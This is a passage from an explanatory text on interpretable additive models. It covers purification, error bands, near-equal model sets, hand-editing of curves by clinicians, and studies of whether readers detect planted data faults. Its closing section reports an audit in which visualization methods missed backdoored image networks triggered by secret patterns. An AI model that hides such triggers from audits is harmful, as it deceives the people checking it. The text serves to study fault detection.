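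Purification is thus a convention that makes plots comparable, provided everyone uses the same population. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the right choice, but analysts seldom know it. They tried three substitutes: treating all combinations as equally common, counting combinations in the training data, and blending the two. On a model trained to imitate COMPAS, the choice considerably changed the strength of the effects, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it also reversed any. A hospital reviewing a model for its own use would do best to weight combinations by how common they are among its own patients.

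The paper gives the example of a boosted-tree model of California house prices. Its heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The data had no houses there, so these cells had no effect on accuracy. Purification removed the high values over the ocean, which Lengerich and colleagues traced to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

EBMs need less correction because they fit the curves before the heat maps. In an EBM of intensive-care deaths, purification barely changed the age curve but did change the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appeared in many heat maps. The shape of that curve around a value of 50 depended on which population the researchers used. Purified curves can also look rougher than the originals because they take on noise that was hidden in the heat maps.

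Whether two inputs interact depends on the scale used for the model's output. A product of two positive inputs takes a heat map to show, but its logarithm is $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, which can be shown with two curves. Most models that predict a yes or no add up each input's contribution to the log-odds, so two inputs that don't interact on that scale can still interact in their effect on the probability.

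### What partial dependence plots leave out

In the product model, the partial dependence plot for $x_1$ is the same as the purified curve. It is flat when $x_2$ is balanced and has a slope of 0.6 when $x_2$ is +1 for 80% of people. But the plot doesn't include the heat map, so someone looking at the flat line can't tell that changing $x_1$ reverses the prediction for every person.

When inputs are correlated, the unrealistic cases that the method creates can even reverse part of the plot. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, with the values -1, 0 and 1 equally common, and a model computes

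$$x_1 + 3(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

For real people the squared part is zero, and the prediction rises from -1 to 0 to 1. With $x_1$ set to -1 for everyone, the squared differences are 0, 1 and 4, so the squared part averages 5 and the plotted value is -1 + 5 = 4. The plotted value is 2 when $x_1$ is set to 0 and 6 when it is set to 1.

The plot therefore shows the lowest risk in the middle, but the model predicts the lowest risk for real people at -1. Two thirds of the people used to calculate each plotted point have combinations of inputs that never occur. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't reveal the squared part, so another model without it could have the same accuracy and a straight plot.

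Purification doesn't give a unique answer when two inputs are always equal. Lengerich and colleagues' guarantee of uniqueness excludes cases in which one input completely determines another. Someone who finds such a pair has to collect data in which the two differ, drop one of them, or report them as a group.

### What error bands leave out

Noise alone can produce different curves from two samples of the same population. Suppose 20 patients fall in a narrow range of blood pressure and each has a 10% risk of dying. There is a 12% chance that none of them dies and a 13% chance that at least four do, so the range can look safe or at least twice as dangerous as it is.

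A band drawn by refitting the model to resampled records can miss this. If none of the 20 patients died, no resampled dataset can contain a death in that range, so every refit will tend to put the curve low there. The band may then be narrow and in the wrong place.

Refitting one method on resampled data also doesn't show how the choice of method affects the curves. If splines smooth away a jump, they'll do so in every resample, and if a best-first EBM doesn't use race, most of its refits won't either. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found that models fitted to resampled data can be too similar to represent the full range of models that fit well.

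A band can also be too wide if some refits put an effect in a curve and others put it in a heat map, because the curve then varies even though the predictions don't. Similarly, the bars and the distance weighting of the molecule model could change scale together without changing its predictions. Purifying each refit before drawing the band removes this source of variation.

Fang and colleagues tested how often EBM bands contain the truth. They simulated 1,000 records with between 5 and 20 inputs, and refitted ordinary EBMs on 250 resamples to get 95% intervals for the model's total. These intervals should contain the true total 95% of the time:

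| Number of inputs | Ordinary EBM, resampled | Fang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 37% | 95.1% |
| 15 | 45% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 51% | 94.8% |

With 5 inputs, the new intervals were almost seven times as wide as the resampled ones, and the computation took 3 seconds instead of 26. The ordinary EBM predicted better in these simulations, with a typical error of 0.51 compared with 0.66. A team could reasonably use the ordinary EBM for predictions while distrusting its bands.

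The table measures coverage of the whole sum, which doesn't guarantee that the band around each curve is right, because errors in two curves can cancel in the total. Fang and colleagues also found good coverage for the bands around individual curves, but in a simpler example with four inputs.

The theory assumes that no true curve has a jump, but treatment thresholds and coding errors, which reviewers most want to find, produce jumps. One of the simulated curves contained a step, and coverage of the total stayed close to 95%, but this doesn't show how the band behaved next to the step. The theory also requires the inputs to be sufficiently distinct, so it doesn't solve concurvity.

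The method isn't ready for most of the models in the earlier cases. Its theory covers numerical outcomes with a constant amount of noise. Fang and colleagues leave to future work both yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or rearrest, and heat maps that share inputs with other terms.

When a second team repeats a study on independent data, an interval for the new model's prediction has to be $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as an interval for the truth, because both models contain noise. Two hospitals can therefore get predictions that differ by more than one model's interval would suggest, even if neither made a mistake.

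### Choosing among near-equal models

Software normally returns one model, but researchers can also compute the whole set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Zhong and colleagues developed a way to compute it for additive models with few steps in their curves. They include every model that satisfies

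$$L(\omega) \le 1.01\,L^*$$

where $\omega$ is the list of step heights, $L$ is the model's loss on the training data (including penalties for complexity), and $L^*$ is the lowest loss that any such model achieves. The limit of 1% is the analyst's choice.

If the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best model. The set of models whose loss is below a given limit is then close to an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each step height. The program looks for the largest ellipsoid that lies almost entirely inside this set. It can then use the ellipsoid to quickly check whether a requested curve belongs to the set, or to find the closest curve that does.

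Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this on 768 records used to predict diabetes. The curve for blood pressure fell overall but jumped at about 60. In 0.04 seconds, the program found a nearly equally accurate model whose curve never rises. The researchers also tried two ways of flattening the jump by hand. The program showed that both fell outside the set of nearly equally accurate models, a warning that an expert who redraws a curve freely doesn't get. The closest acceptable curves kept a small jump.

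They also used the set to test whether the dip in the P/F ratio curve is real. Of 10,000 models drawn from the set, 7,012 had a drop at about 330, and in some of the others the curve jumped up instead. The bin there held about 0.012% of the records, or roughly three patients, so almost any height would fit the data.

This seems to conflict with the finding that analysts had filled in the average P/F ratio for 60% of patients, because a bin with three patients can't contain them all. The two results most likely concern neighbouring bins, one with a few real measurements and the other with thousands of imputed ones. A reader who took the disagreement among models as proof that the dip was noise could overlook a serious fault in the data.

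The figure of 70% isn't the probability that the drop is real either. The program samples evenly from the ellipsoid, and in many dimensions nearly all of an ellipsoid's volume is close to its surface. With 40 step heights, half the volume lies in the outermost 2% of the radius, so most sampled models have a loss close to the worst allowed.

"Nearly as accurate" can also include models that fit the data detectably worse. The EBM that Chang and colleagues fitted to the Broward County records had an average log loss of 0.586, so a 1% increase would be about 0.006 per person. Over 6,172 people, that adds up to about 36, so the better model makes the observed outcomes about $e^{36}$ times as probable. Zhong and colleagues found that the models in their sets predict new records equally well, so the difference hardly matters for accuracy, but it does matter for a claim that two curves are equally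 consistent with the data.

Choosing among models that are about equally accurate lets people pick the curve they already believe. If the pneumonia researchers had asked for such a model in which asthma raises the risk, and the program had found one, the plot would have looked right to every doctor, and nobody would have asked why the asthmatics in the records were surviving. In the diabetes example, the program was asked for a model in which risk never rises with blood pressure, which is odd because diabetes and high blood pressure often occur together. The program checks only whether a curve fits the data, so it would also have looked for a rising curve if asked.

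When several curves fit equally well and no expert chooses among them, a default setting or random starting point determines which one the model uses, without regard to medicine or physics. Choosing the physically sensible curve is reasonable when the aim is a model that will still work in new conditions, but that curve can't then serve as evidence for the belief used to select it. To keep the belief separate from the evidence, a team could write down the expected direction of each effect before seeing any plots, and publish the range of curves that fit about equally well alongside the one it chose.

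Choosing a model based on belief is hardest to justify when the person choosing benefits from the result. A company that wants its risk score to look unbiased could search for a nearly as accurate model with a flat race curve, and the Broward County comparison suggests it might find one. People can also manipulate plots and other explanations to hide what a model does.

A safer use of the set is to look for what all its models share. In the diabetes data, Zhong and colleagues calculated the smallest and largest importance that each input can have in any near-equal model. Glucose was the most important input throughout the set, so this finding doesn't depend on which model the software returned. But glucose may predict the label so well partly because doctors use a glucose test to diagnose diabetes, which means glucose helps to define the label, as bilirubin did for the liver score.

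## Clinicians and engineers who edit the curves

Someone who edits a curve by hand can give it any shape, whereas a search among nearly equal models returns only curves that fit the data about as well as the original. GAM Changer is an open-source program for hand-editing the curves of additive models, which statisticians call generalized additive models (GAMs). *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, the edits that physicians on the research team chose, and a trial with seven data scientists.

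### Reshaping a curve with a mouse

GAM Changer runs in a web browser on the user's own computer. The user loads a trained model and a sample of records, and the program draws one term at a time, starting with the most important. A histogram underneath shows how many records support each part of the curve. The user draws a box around a stretch of the curve and either drags it up or down or picks another tool. Suppose the stretch has four steps with heights of 1, 3, 2 and 7, all equally wide and with the same number of records:

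| Tool | New heights |
|---|---|
| Align with the left end | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Interpolate | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Force the curve to rise | 1, 2.5, 2.5, 7 |
| Delete | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

After each edit, the program recalculates the accuracy, the AUC and the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The user can see these for all the records, for those in the selected stretch of the curve, or for one group, such as women. Small edits barely change the overall figures. Raising the pneumonia model's curve for the oldest patients affected 28 of 5,000 records and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients. Both survived, but the edited model predicted that they would die.

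Another panel shows who else an edit affects. For every other input, it compares the patients in the selected stretch with all patients:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the selected patients in bin $k$ of that input, and $q_k$ is the share of all patients in that bin. The inputs with the largest distances go to the top of the list. For the oldest pneumonia patients, sex was near the top because most of them were women.

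The program saves every edit as a snapshot of the model, with the time and a message describing the change. Users can add their reasons, undo an edit or go back to an earlier version. They must confirm every edit before saving the model. In the demonstration notebook *gam changer adult.ipynb*, loading a saved history produces an edited copy and leaves the original model unchanged. Wang and colleagues don't mention requiring users to give a reason or get a second person's approval.

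### What the physicians changed

Most of the published edits are to a model that predicts whether a child should be treated for sepsis, using vital signs and words such as "fever" from the stated reason for the visit. It was trained on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. A physician edited it during a video call with three researchers. A researcher edited the pneumonia model after discussing the edits with a physician.

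| Model and input | Learned pattern | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, temperature | Peak at about 96 °F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5 °F |
| Sepsis, temperature | Dip at 103–104 °F | Flattened |
| Sepsis, temperature | Small dips at 104–105.5 °F | Forced to rise |
| Sepsis, breathing rate | Risk falls when the rate is more than 21 below normal | Flattened |
| Sepsis, breathing rate | Risk fluctuates from 7 to 40 above normal | Forced to rise |
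| Sepsis, blood pressure | Risk falls when pressure is more than 15 below normal | Raised to the level at 15 below |
| Pneumonia, age | Risk falls above 100 | Set to the level just below 100 |
| Pneumonia, age | Risk jumps between 86 and 87 | Straight line from 81 to 87 |

The physician's usual reason was that nothing in physiology explained the pattern. The model might miss a child whose temperature fell into one of the dips, and the child might die. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

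The choice of tool also involved medical judgement. For fast breathing, the physician rejected a straight line because it would have removed a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Many children in that range have asthma or a mild lung infection and don't need treatment for sepsis. Forcing the curve to rise kept most of the plateau.

Only 19 of 5,000 children had a blood pressure more than 20 below normal, and the team thought most of those readings were errors. The team still gave these children a high score because they considered a missed case of sepsis worse than a false alarm. A hospital could avoid many of those false alarms if its software flagged implausible readings for checking.

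The label in this dataset records whether doctors treated a child for sepsis, not whether the child had it. The physician suspected that the dip at 103–104 °F appeared because doctors first wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down. If so, the original curve described the doctors' behaviour correctly, and the edit moved it closer to what the child needed. The edited model would then score worse on held-out records even though the edit was good.

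Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021) argue in *GAM CHANGER*, a paper on the prototype, that the edit for the oldest pneumonia patients is likely to make the model work better on new data. Neither paper reports an edited model's accuracy on patients left out of training.

### Seven data scientists and one loan curve

For the user study, Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists through the EBM software's online forum. All seven built additive models at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. In sessions of about an hour, they thought aloud while editing a model of loan repayment, and they had a list of suggested edits to try.

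Volunteers who already used the related software rated the program on a scale of 1 to 7. Their average scores were 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. The study had no comparison tool and didn't measure whether the edits improved the model.

All seven interviewees had seen counterintuitive curves at work, and most already corrected them by changing the inputs. Two who worked in finance had to remove such patterns because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants.

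The participants disagreed about a suggestion to raise the score of applicants with almost no debt. The model gave these applicants a lower chance of repaying than those whose debts were 3% to 8% of their income. Five participants thought the pattern made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of borrowing, but two of the five raised the score anyway. One of the two wanted a curve that moved in a single direction and thought that other inputs covered borrowing experience, while the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third participant wanted to ask finance experts first, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out small bumps.

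One participant worried that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The edit history would at least show an auditor what that person had changed.

### What to do about a suspicious curve

Editing is one of several possible responses, and the earlier cases suggest when each is defensible:

| Response | Defensible when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the curve alone | It is accurate for the intended use | An insurer using the asthma pattern |
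| Edit the curve | Someone has found the cause, and the other terms don't depend on the fault | Healthy heart rates coded as 0 |
| Retrain with a constraint | Experts are sure of the direction over the whole range | Tumour stage and survival |
| Drop the input | It leaks the label, or its meaning will change in use | Bilirubin in the liver-score model |
| Collect the missing variable | Something unrecorded probably explains the curve, and the decision can wait | Soil type in Christchurch |
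| Abandon the model | The data can't answer the question, and no available repair makes up for that | Choosing patients for home treatment from hospital records alone |

A team can also look for a nearly equal model without the pattern, though this doesn't explain where the pattern came from.

*ParamBoost* (2026) lets the analyst constrain a curve's curvature as well as its direction during training, for example to require that each extra unit adds less than the one before. This is useful if theory predicts diminishing effects, but it adds another assumption that could be wrong.

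### How one edit upsets the other terms

Training fits all the terms together, so a term may be right only in combination with another. In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 patients, and 1,000 of them have diabetes. Of those, 900 take a drug that lowers their risk of death. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model adds percentage points instead of log-odds. It starts at a 10% risk of death, adds 6 points for diabetes and subtracts 4 for the drug.

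In this example the drug works and patients will go on taking it, but the doctors remember the asthma case and wrongly suspect that the drug is only a sign that a patient gets more attention. They can delete the drug's term or retrain the model without that input. Deleting a centred term gives everyone its average effect, here -4 × 0.09 = -0.36 points.

| Patients | Number | Actual risk | Prediction, term deleted | Prediction, input dropped and model retrained |
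|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 9,000 | 10% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Diabetes, taking the drug | 900 | 12% | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| Diabetes, not taking it | 100 | 16% | 15.6% | 12.4% |

Deleting the term makes the model overstate the risk for the 900 treated patients, because it still adds the full 6 points for diabetes. Retraining shrinks the diabetes term to 2.4 points, which is about right for the treated patients but understates the risk for the 100 untreated ones. A reader of the retrained model would see only a modest, plausible effect of diabetes.

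Holding the edited term at zero and refitting the others is the same as dropping the input. The team therefore has to decide what the suspicious term represents. Deleting the race term worked in the invented example of race and district, but the same approach fails here because the drug term corrects the diabetes term for most patients with diabetes.

Accuracy might not reveal this mistake. If the model predicts death only when the estimated risk is above 50%, none of these predictions crosses that threshold, so accuracy stays the same. Comparing predicted and actual death rates among patients taking the drug would reveal the mistake.

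The published edits also did not change the ten heat maps in each of Wang and colleagues' medical models, so a heat map that includes age could still lower the score of some patients over 100.

### Experts who chose a wind farm's terms

In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) had experts help decide which terms a model should contain. The model controls a simulation of a 370 MW wind farm off the Belgian coast. The farm schedules its output in advance, and every 15 minutes it pays or receives money for any deviation. It can help the grid and reduce its own costs by cutting output when the grid has too much power.

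A neural network learned to do this by trial and error, but wind farms rarely use such controllers because nobody can see how they decide. The researchers trained an EBM to copy the network. The full copy had five curves and ten heat maps, while the expert version had one curve and six heat maps, chosen so that a market expert could justify every action to the grid operator.

One rejected curve raised the farm's output if the farm had produced more than scheduled in the current 15 minutes, and lowered it if the farm had produced less. This makes sense while the farm is deliberately cutting output, because it continues the same strategy. But a deviation can also come from a bad wind forecast, and the controller would then keep following the forecast error whatever the grid needed. The researchers replaced the curve with a heat map that combines the deviation so far with the estimated forecast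 error.

| Controller | Average cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 |
| Simple price threshold | 1.47 |
| Full EBM, 15 terms | 0.36 |
| Expert EBM, 7 terms | 0.63 |
| Expert EBM, weighted training | 0.58 |
| Neural network | 0.21 |

The expert version explained 57% of the variation in the network's actions, compared with 61% for the full EBM. This four-percentage-point drop raised costs by 75%. Weighted training, which prioritizes copying the network's most profitable actions, recovered part of the difference. If the remaining gap of €0.22 held all year, it would cost a farm of this size about €2.9 million.

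In return, the operator gets a controller whose actions people can defend. The paper doesn't test whether the rejected terms would have harmed the grid, so the benefit of removing them is harder to judge than the downside.

### The surprising curve may be right

The wind-farm model also had a curve that looked wrong but was probably right. Bruninx and colleagues expected the farm to cut output more as the estimated price became more negative. Instead, it cut output most sharply between -€150 and -€200 per MWh, and less on either side. They found that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate was in this range. Other companies' automatic controllers may react only when the estimate falls below -€200, which would reduce the risk within the range that everyone reacts at once and overshoots.

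Forcing the curve to only rise or only fall would have removed this pattern. But the explanation is still a guess, and the pattern could become harmful if other companies change their thresholds.

The peaks that Lengerich and colleagues studied in creatinine and sodium curves are a medical parallel. A doctor who smoothed them out would have made the model more plausible but removed a clue about how treatment thresholds affect patients.

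Experts can also find explanations too easily. The sepsis model gave the lowest risk to children who took about five fewer breaths a minute than normal for their age. Wang and colleagues accepted this pattern because healthy adults breathe at the lower end of the official normal range, but the patients were children and the input was already adjusted for age.

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes how two senior physicians and a model developer in Münster reviewed an EBM with 85 terms that predicts return to intensive care. They agreed beforehand to look for four kinds of problem: unfair differences in care, artefacts in the data, conflicts with medical knowledge, and effects that nobody could interpret. In four hours they found problems in 33 terms and removed 18 of them.

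The team found that five of the curves were for a blood-clotting test that the hospital had measured differently since 2019, so what the model had learned from older records no longer applied. But they also noticed that they tended to invent explanations without clear evidence and trusted the algorithm more when a curve was hard to interpret. They expect other reviewers would often make different choices.

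Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that the review made the model generalize better, because its AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. But the AUC had been 0.681 before they added five heat maps, which the team then removed. Removing the other 13 terms barely changed the AUC.

### What evidence should an edit need?

An editor should at least look at the records behind a curve before changing it. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, did this for an EBM that detects overshooting tops in satellite images, which are domes of cloud that rise above the flat top of a thunderstorm and often accompany severe weather. The model's brightness curve had a spike at dark values, which the researchers first attributed to shadows. When they highlighted the pixels responsible, they found small, low clouds and other dark areas instead. They found no values that dark inside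 the storms' flat tops in the training images, so they flattened the spike.

They also stretched the curve for cloud texture and shifted it downwards. Together, the edits raised the share of labelled pixels that the model found from 7.0% to 14.4%, and lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 51.9% to 48.7%. This is weak evidence that the edits helped, because the edited model flagged more than twice as many pixels, and lowering the original model's threshold would also have flagged more. The labels marked storm activity in general rather than overshooting tops, so neither figure measures performance on the intended task.

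Mitchell and colleagues found that too much fine-tuning made the model worse. They advise basing the first edits only on training data, then checking them on separate data, and not making major changes because of a single image.

The more records support a curve, the more evidence an edit should need. Where there are very few, as for pneumonia patients over 100, a cautious expert's opinion may be the best guide. Where there are thousands, the editor should have to show why those records are unsuitable for the model's intended use. Treatment records could show this for asthma, but not how high to set the asthma term.

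A second expert could draw the expected curve without seeing the first expert's. If the two experts disagree, as the data scientists did about debt, the edit rests on a personal judgement. The hospital could then run the original and edited models side by side, without acting on either, and examine the patients whose predictions differ.

### Edited models in use

None of these studies followed an edited model into use. In 2021, Wang and colleagues planned to deploy edited models in healthcare and monitor them. In 2022, they planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and study it over time, but they had no results. Bruninx and colleagues tested their controller only in simulation, and Mitchell and colleagues state that their model isn't meant for deployment. The closest evidence is a remark by one of the seven data scientists, who had found that smoothing small bumps and forcing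 curves to run in one direction improved accuracy in deployment, but the paper gives no figures.

A study of the sepsis model in use couldn't rely on the label from its training data. If an alarm prompts doctors to treat a child, the child will be recorded as treated and the alarm will seem correct, whether or not the child had sepsis. The study would need to count deaths, organ failure and unnecessary antibiotics instead. Randomly assigning doctors to the original or the edited model would show whether the edits made a difference.

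## Experiments on whether readers notice the faults

Every repair in the earlier cases began when someone noticed an odd curve and took it seriously. Those people were often experts in this kind of model, and the published examples include only faults that someone found. To measure how often readers find faults, researchers have to plant some and count how many the readers notice.

A reader can overlook an odd feature, or see it and accept it as normal. Readers can also invent a reason for a bump that is only noise. These errors need different remedies. For example, a larger plot may help someone who overlooked a spike, but not someone who saw it and thought it made sense.

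### A spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into American census data from 1994. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each explored the data and a model trained to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an EBM and its plots, and the other five had boosted trees and plots of SHAP values.

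One planted fault resembled the P/F ratio problem in the hospital records. For 10% of the people earning over $50,000, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average in the data. They left low earners' ages unchanged. This made high earners more common among people listed as 38, and the model's predictions spiked at that age. The researchers then asked participants about the relationship between age and income. They counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further as noticing the problem.

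| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Average age filled in for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| A model of 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

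An experienced data scientist could recognise the last two problems without finding anything odd in a plot. Participants noticed the four faults planted in the data 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the questions pointed them to the right inputs and the scoring was generous. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

With so few people, the detection rates are very imprecise. Four out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 65%. The published counts also combine the two groups, so they don't show whether the EBM's plots made the spike easier to notice. The check that Chen and colleagues later automated would probably have flagged a problem at 38.

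### Seeing the spike and explaining it away

One participant with EBM plots noticed that age 38 had the highest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant read the plot correctly but treated a description of the model as a reason to believe the model. Another participant, who used SHAP plots, ran a statistical test on age, found that the result agreed with the plots, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test used the same altered data, so it could only reproduce the fault.

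Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. One respondent asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another, with only two months' experience, worried that the spike between 35 and 39 described a particular group who would soon be older. The researchers present this as careful reasoning, and it did make the respondent doubt the model. But the explanation was wrong, because the spike came from missing ages that had been filled in with the average. Someone who believed the explanation might collect newer data, and if missing ages were again filled in with the average, the spike would return at the new average.

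A third participant approved of the model giving widowed people a higher chance of a large income, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. The plot showed nothing about inheritance. The researchers hadn't planted a fault in marital status, so the pattern may have been real, but the participant accepted it because an explanation came easily to mind.

For about half of the survey's participants, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. Participants who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, and among them, those with EBM plots were more sceptical than those with SHAP plots. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as participants with correct plots did, and were no more likely to mention a suspicion. Across all groups, 18.3% rated the model as unready and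 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds leaned towards deploying it.

The participants had nothing to lose by approving a bad model, and they saw prepared plots rather than exploring the data themselves. A hospital's own reviewers might be more cautious, but they might also be under pressure to approve a model that colleagues had spent a year building.

### People who understood the plots trusted the model less

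Few of the people surveyed could explain the vertical axis, although everyone had access to a tutorial. For the curves of individual inputs, 1.9% described the score accurately and 7.5% got it partly right. Another 43% more or less repeated the axis title, and 47.6% didn't understand the plot. Many in this last group thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. Such a reader might mistake a contribution of +0.7 for a 70% chance of a high income.

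People with EBM plots answered more of the factual questions correctly than people with SHAP plots, and reported less mental effort. The two groups looked at different models, so part of the difference could come from the curves themselves rather than how the software displays them.

Participants who read the plots more accurately, or had used machine learning for longer, gave lower ratings for readiness to deploy, while those who found the explanations reasonable gave higher ones. These relationships come from an exploratory analysis, and at least one is weak. The correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was -0.17, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation, although the researchers call it strong. The survey can't show whether teaching people to read the plots would make them more sceptical.

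People who felt they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but reading a height correctly off a plot is easier than judging whether the model should have learned it.

### Comparing readers with and without ready-made plots

The 2020 study had no group working without plots, so it couldn't show whether plots helped. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added such a group. It recruited 119 machine-learning practitioners and used the same census data, with the same false ages and duplicated education input. The control group worked with ordinary boosted trees and no ready-made plots, though they could open hints and write their own code. The others had EBM plots, SHAP plots or an interactive dashboard based on one of the two. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

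| Tools | People | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made plots | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| EBM plots | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Dashboard for an EBM | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Dashboard with SHAP values | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 |

Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The groups given ready-made plots scored barely higher, but they weren't guessing. The researchers had written two of the wrong options to look plausible, one to someone who only glanced at the plots and the other to someone who relied on common assumptions about income. According to the published counts, the EBM group chose one of these in 55 of its 120 answers and an obviously wrong option in only 12.

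Kaur and colleagues conclude that ready-made plots encourage people to settle for the first answer that seems good enough. The control group read more documentation and wrote more code. Across all five groups, people who thought the data probably contained errors tended to answer more questions correctly, and people who were confident in their answers tended to do worse.

The control group could still see plots in some of the hints and draw others, so the experiment compares people who were given plots with people who had to make an effort to get them. The control group's times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes, so a few slow participants may account for much of the difference in time. The five questions measured general understanding, not whether participants had found the false ages.

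The result still counts against relying on a quick look at the curves. A review could require some of the control group's effort by asking readers to predict each curve before they see it, or to calculate the raw outcome rate at any spike. Kaur and colleagues didn't test either remedy.

### Doctors who could read the plots but disagreed about them

Unlike data scientists judging incomes, doctors reviewing a medical model have special knowledge of the subject. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of twelve doctors at a hospital in Münster. The model predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records in MIMIC-III, another version of the Boston data. It had 34 curves and 34 heat maps. A team that included doctors chose eight of these plots, four that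 followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

The twelve doctors watched a ten-minute video about the model and then answered questions on each plot. They read off values correctly in 91% of cases. They also made 360 yes-or-no judgements about the shape of the plots, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30, and got 83% right. Guessing would be right half the time, so if they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 66% of them (0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83). The median doctor was nevertheless "certain" of having understood the plot.

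Specialists judged 89% of the statements correctly and junior doctors 78%. The doctors had the most trouble reading values from curves that showed how much a measurement had varied over the 48 hours, rather than its average. They complained about risks that jumped up and down with small changes in an input, strange values at the extremes, and steps too narrow to find with the cursor. Plots that contradicted medical knowledge were about as easy to read as the others, and heat maps were about as easy to read as curves.

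Several doctors found the heat maps too faint. The researchers had put every plot on the same scale, which made weak interactions almost invisible. A reviewer could view each heat map on both the common scale and its own scale.

Each doctor also decided whether to keep each plot in the model. Hegselmann and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 for these decisions, where 1 means everyone agrees and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce. The doctors had mostly read the plots correctly, but they applied different standards. Some kept most of the plots and said they would treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only the plots that matched their medical knowledge.

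The study doesn't measure how often doctors detect faults, because nobody planted any. Even the team that chose the plots found it hard to decide which ones contradicted medical knowledge. For simplicity, the researchers also didn't show the doctors histograms or error bands. Reviewers can reduce the disagreement by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a problem, as the later Münster team did when it reviewed the readmission model.

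### Faults planted in image models

Researchers cannot draw a whole image-recognition network as a set of curves, so they use pictures that show, for example, which parts of a photograph mattered most to the network. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether five methods of making such pictures give different results for faulty networks. The test used 24 altered networks in seven categories and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting points.

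No people took part. A program compared the pictures, using a measure of distance that matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. For one photograph, the anomaly score of an altered network is

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from its picture to the 12 normal pictures}}{\text{average distance between two normal pictures}}$$

The researchers averaged this score over 50 ordinary photographs. A method counted as detecting an altered network if that network's average was higher than every normal network's.

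All five methods detected the networks trained on noisy or restyled photographs, and most of those trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image. Many of these networks were much less accurate than normal, so an ordinary accuracy test would have detected them without any pictures.

The other 14 networks had subtler faults. Six contained a backdoor, which makes a network misclassify any image with a secret pattern in it. Four were trained on photographs with the answer's code number printed in the corner, three were trained without photographs of one of the 1,000 types of object, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The best method detected seven of the 14 and the worst detected four. No method detected the networks with a missing type of object or the one trained on blurred faces.

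Some of these failures wouldn't happen with an additive model. A picture shows how a network treats one photograph, so a backdoor can stay hidden if none of the 50 photographs contains the secret pattern. An additive model's shape functions cover every value of their inputs, so a special rule for patients aged exactly 43 would appear as a spike in the age curve, even if the reviewer never looked at a patient of that age.

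Objects missing from the training data are a closer parallel to the pneumonia model's fault. A network that has never seen a backpack may treat photographs of other things normally. Similarly, the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve was just a flat line across the normal rates missing from its data.

The program also had the advantage of comparing each altered network with 12 normal ones, whereas a reviewer of an additive model usually sees a single set of curves. Curves from other years or hospitals could give reviewers a similar comparison.

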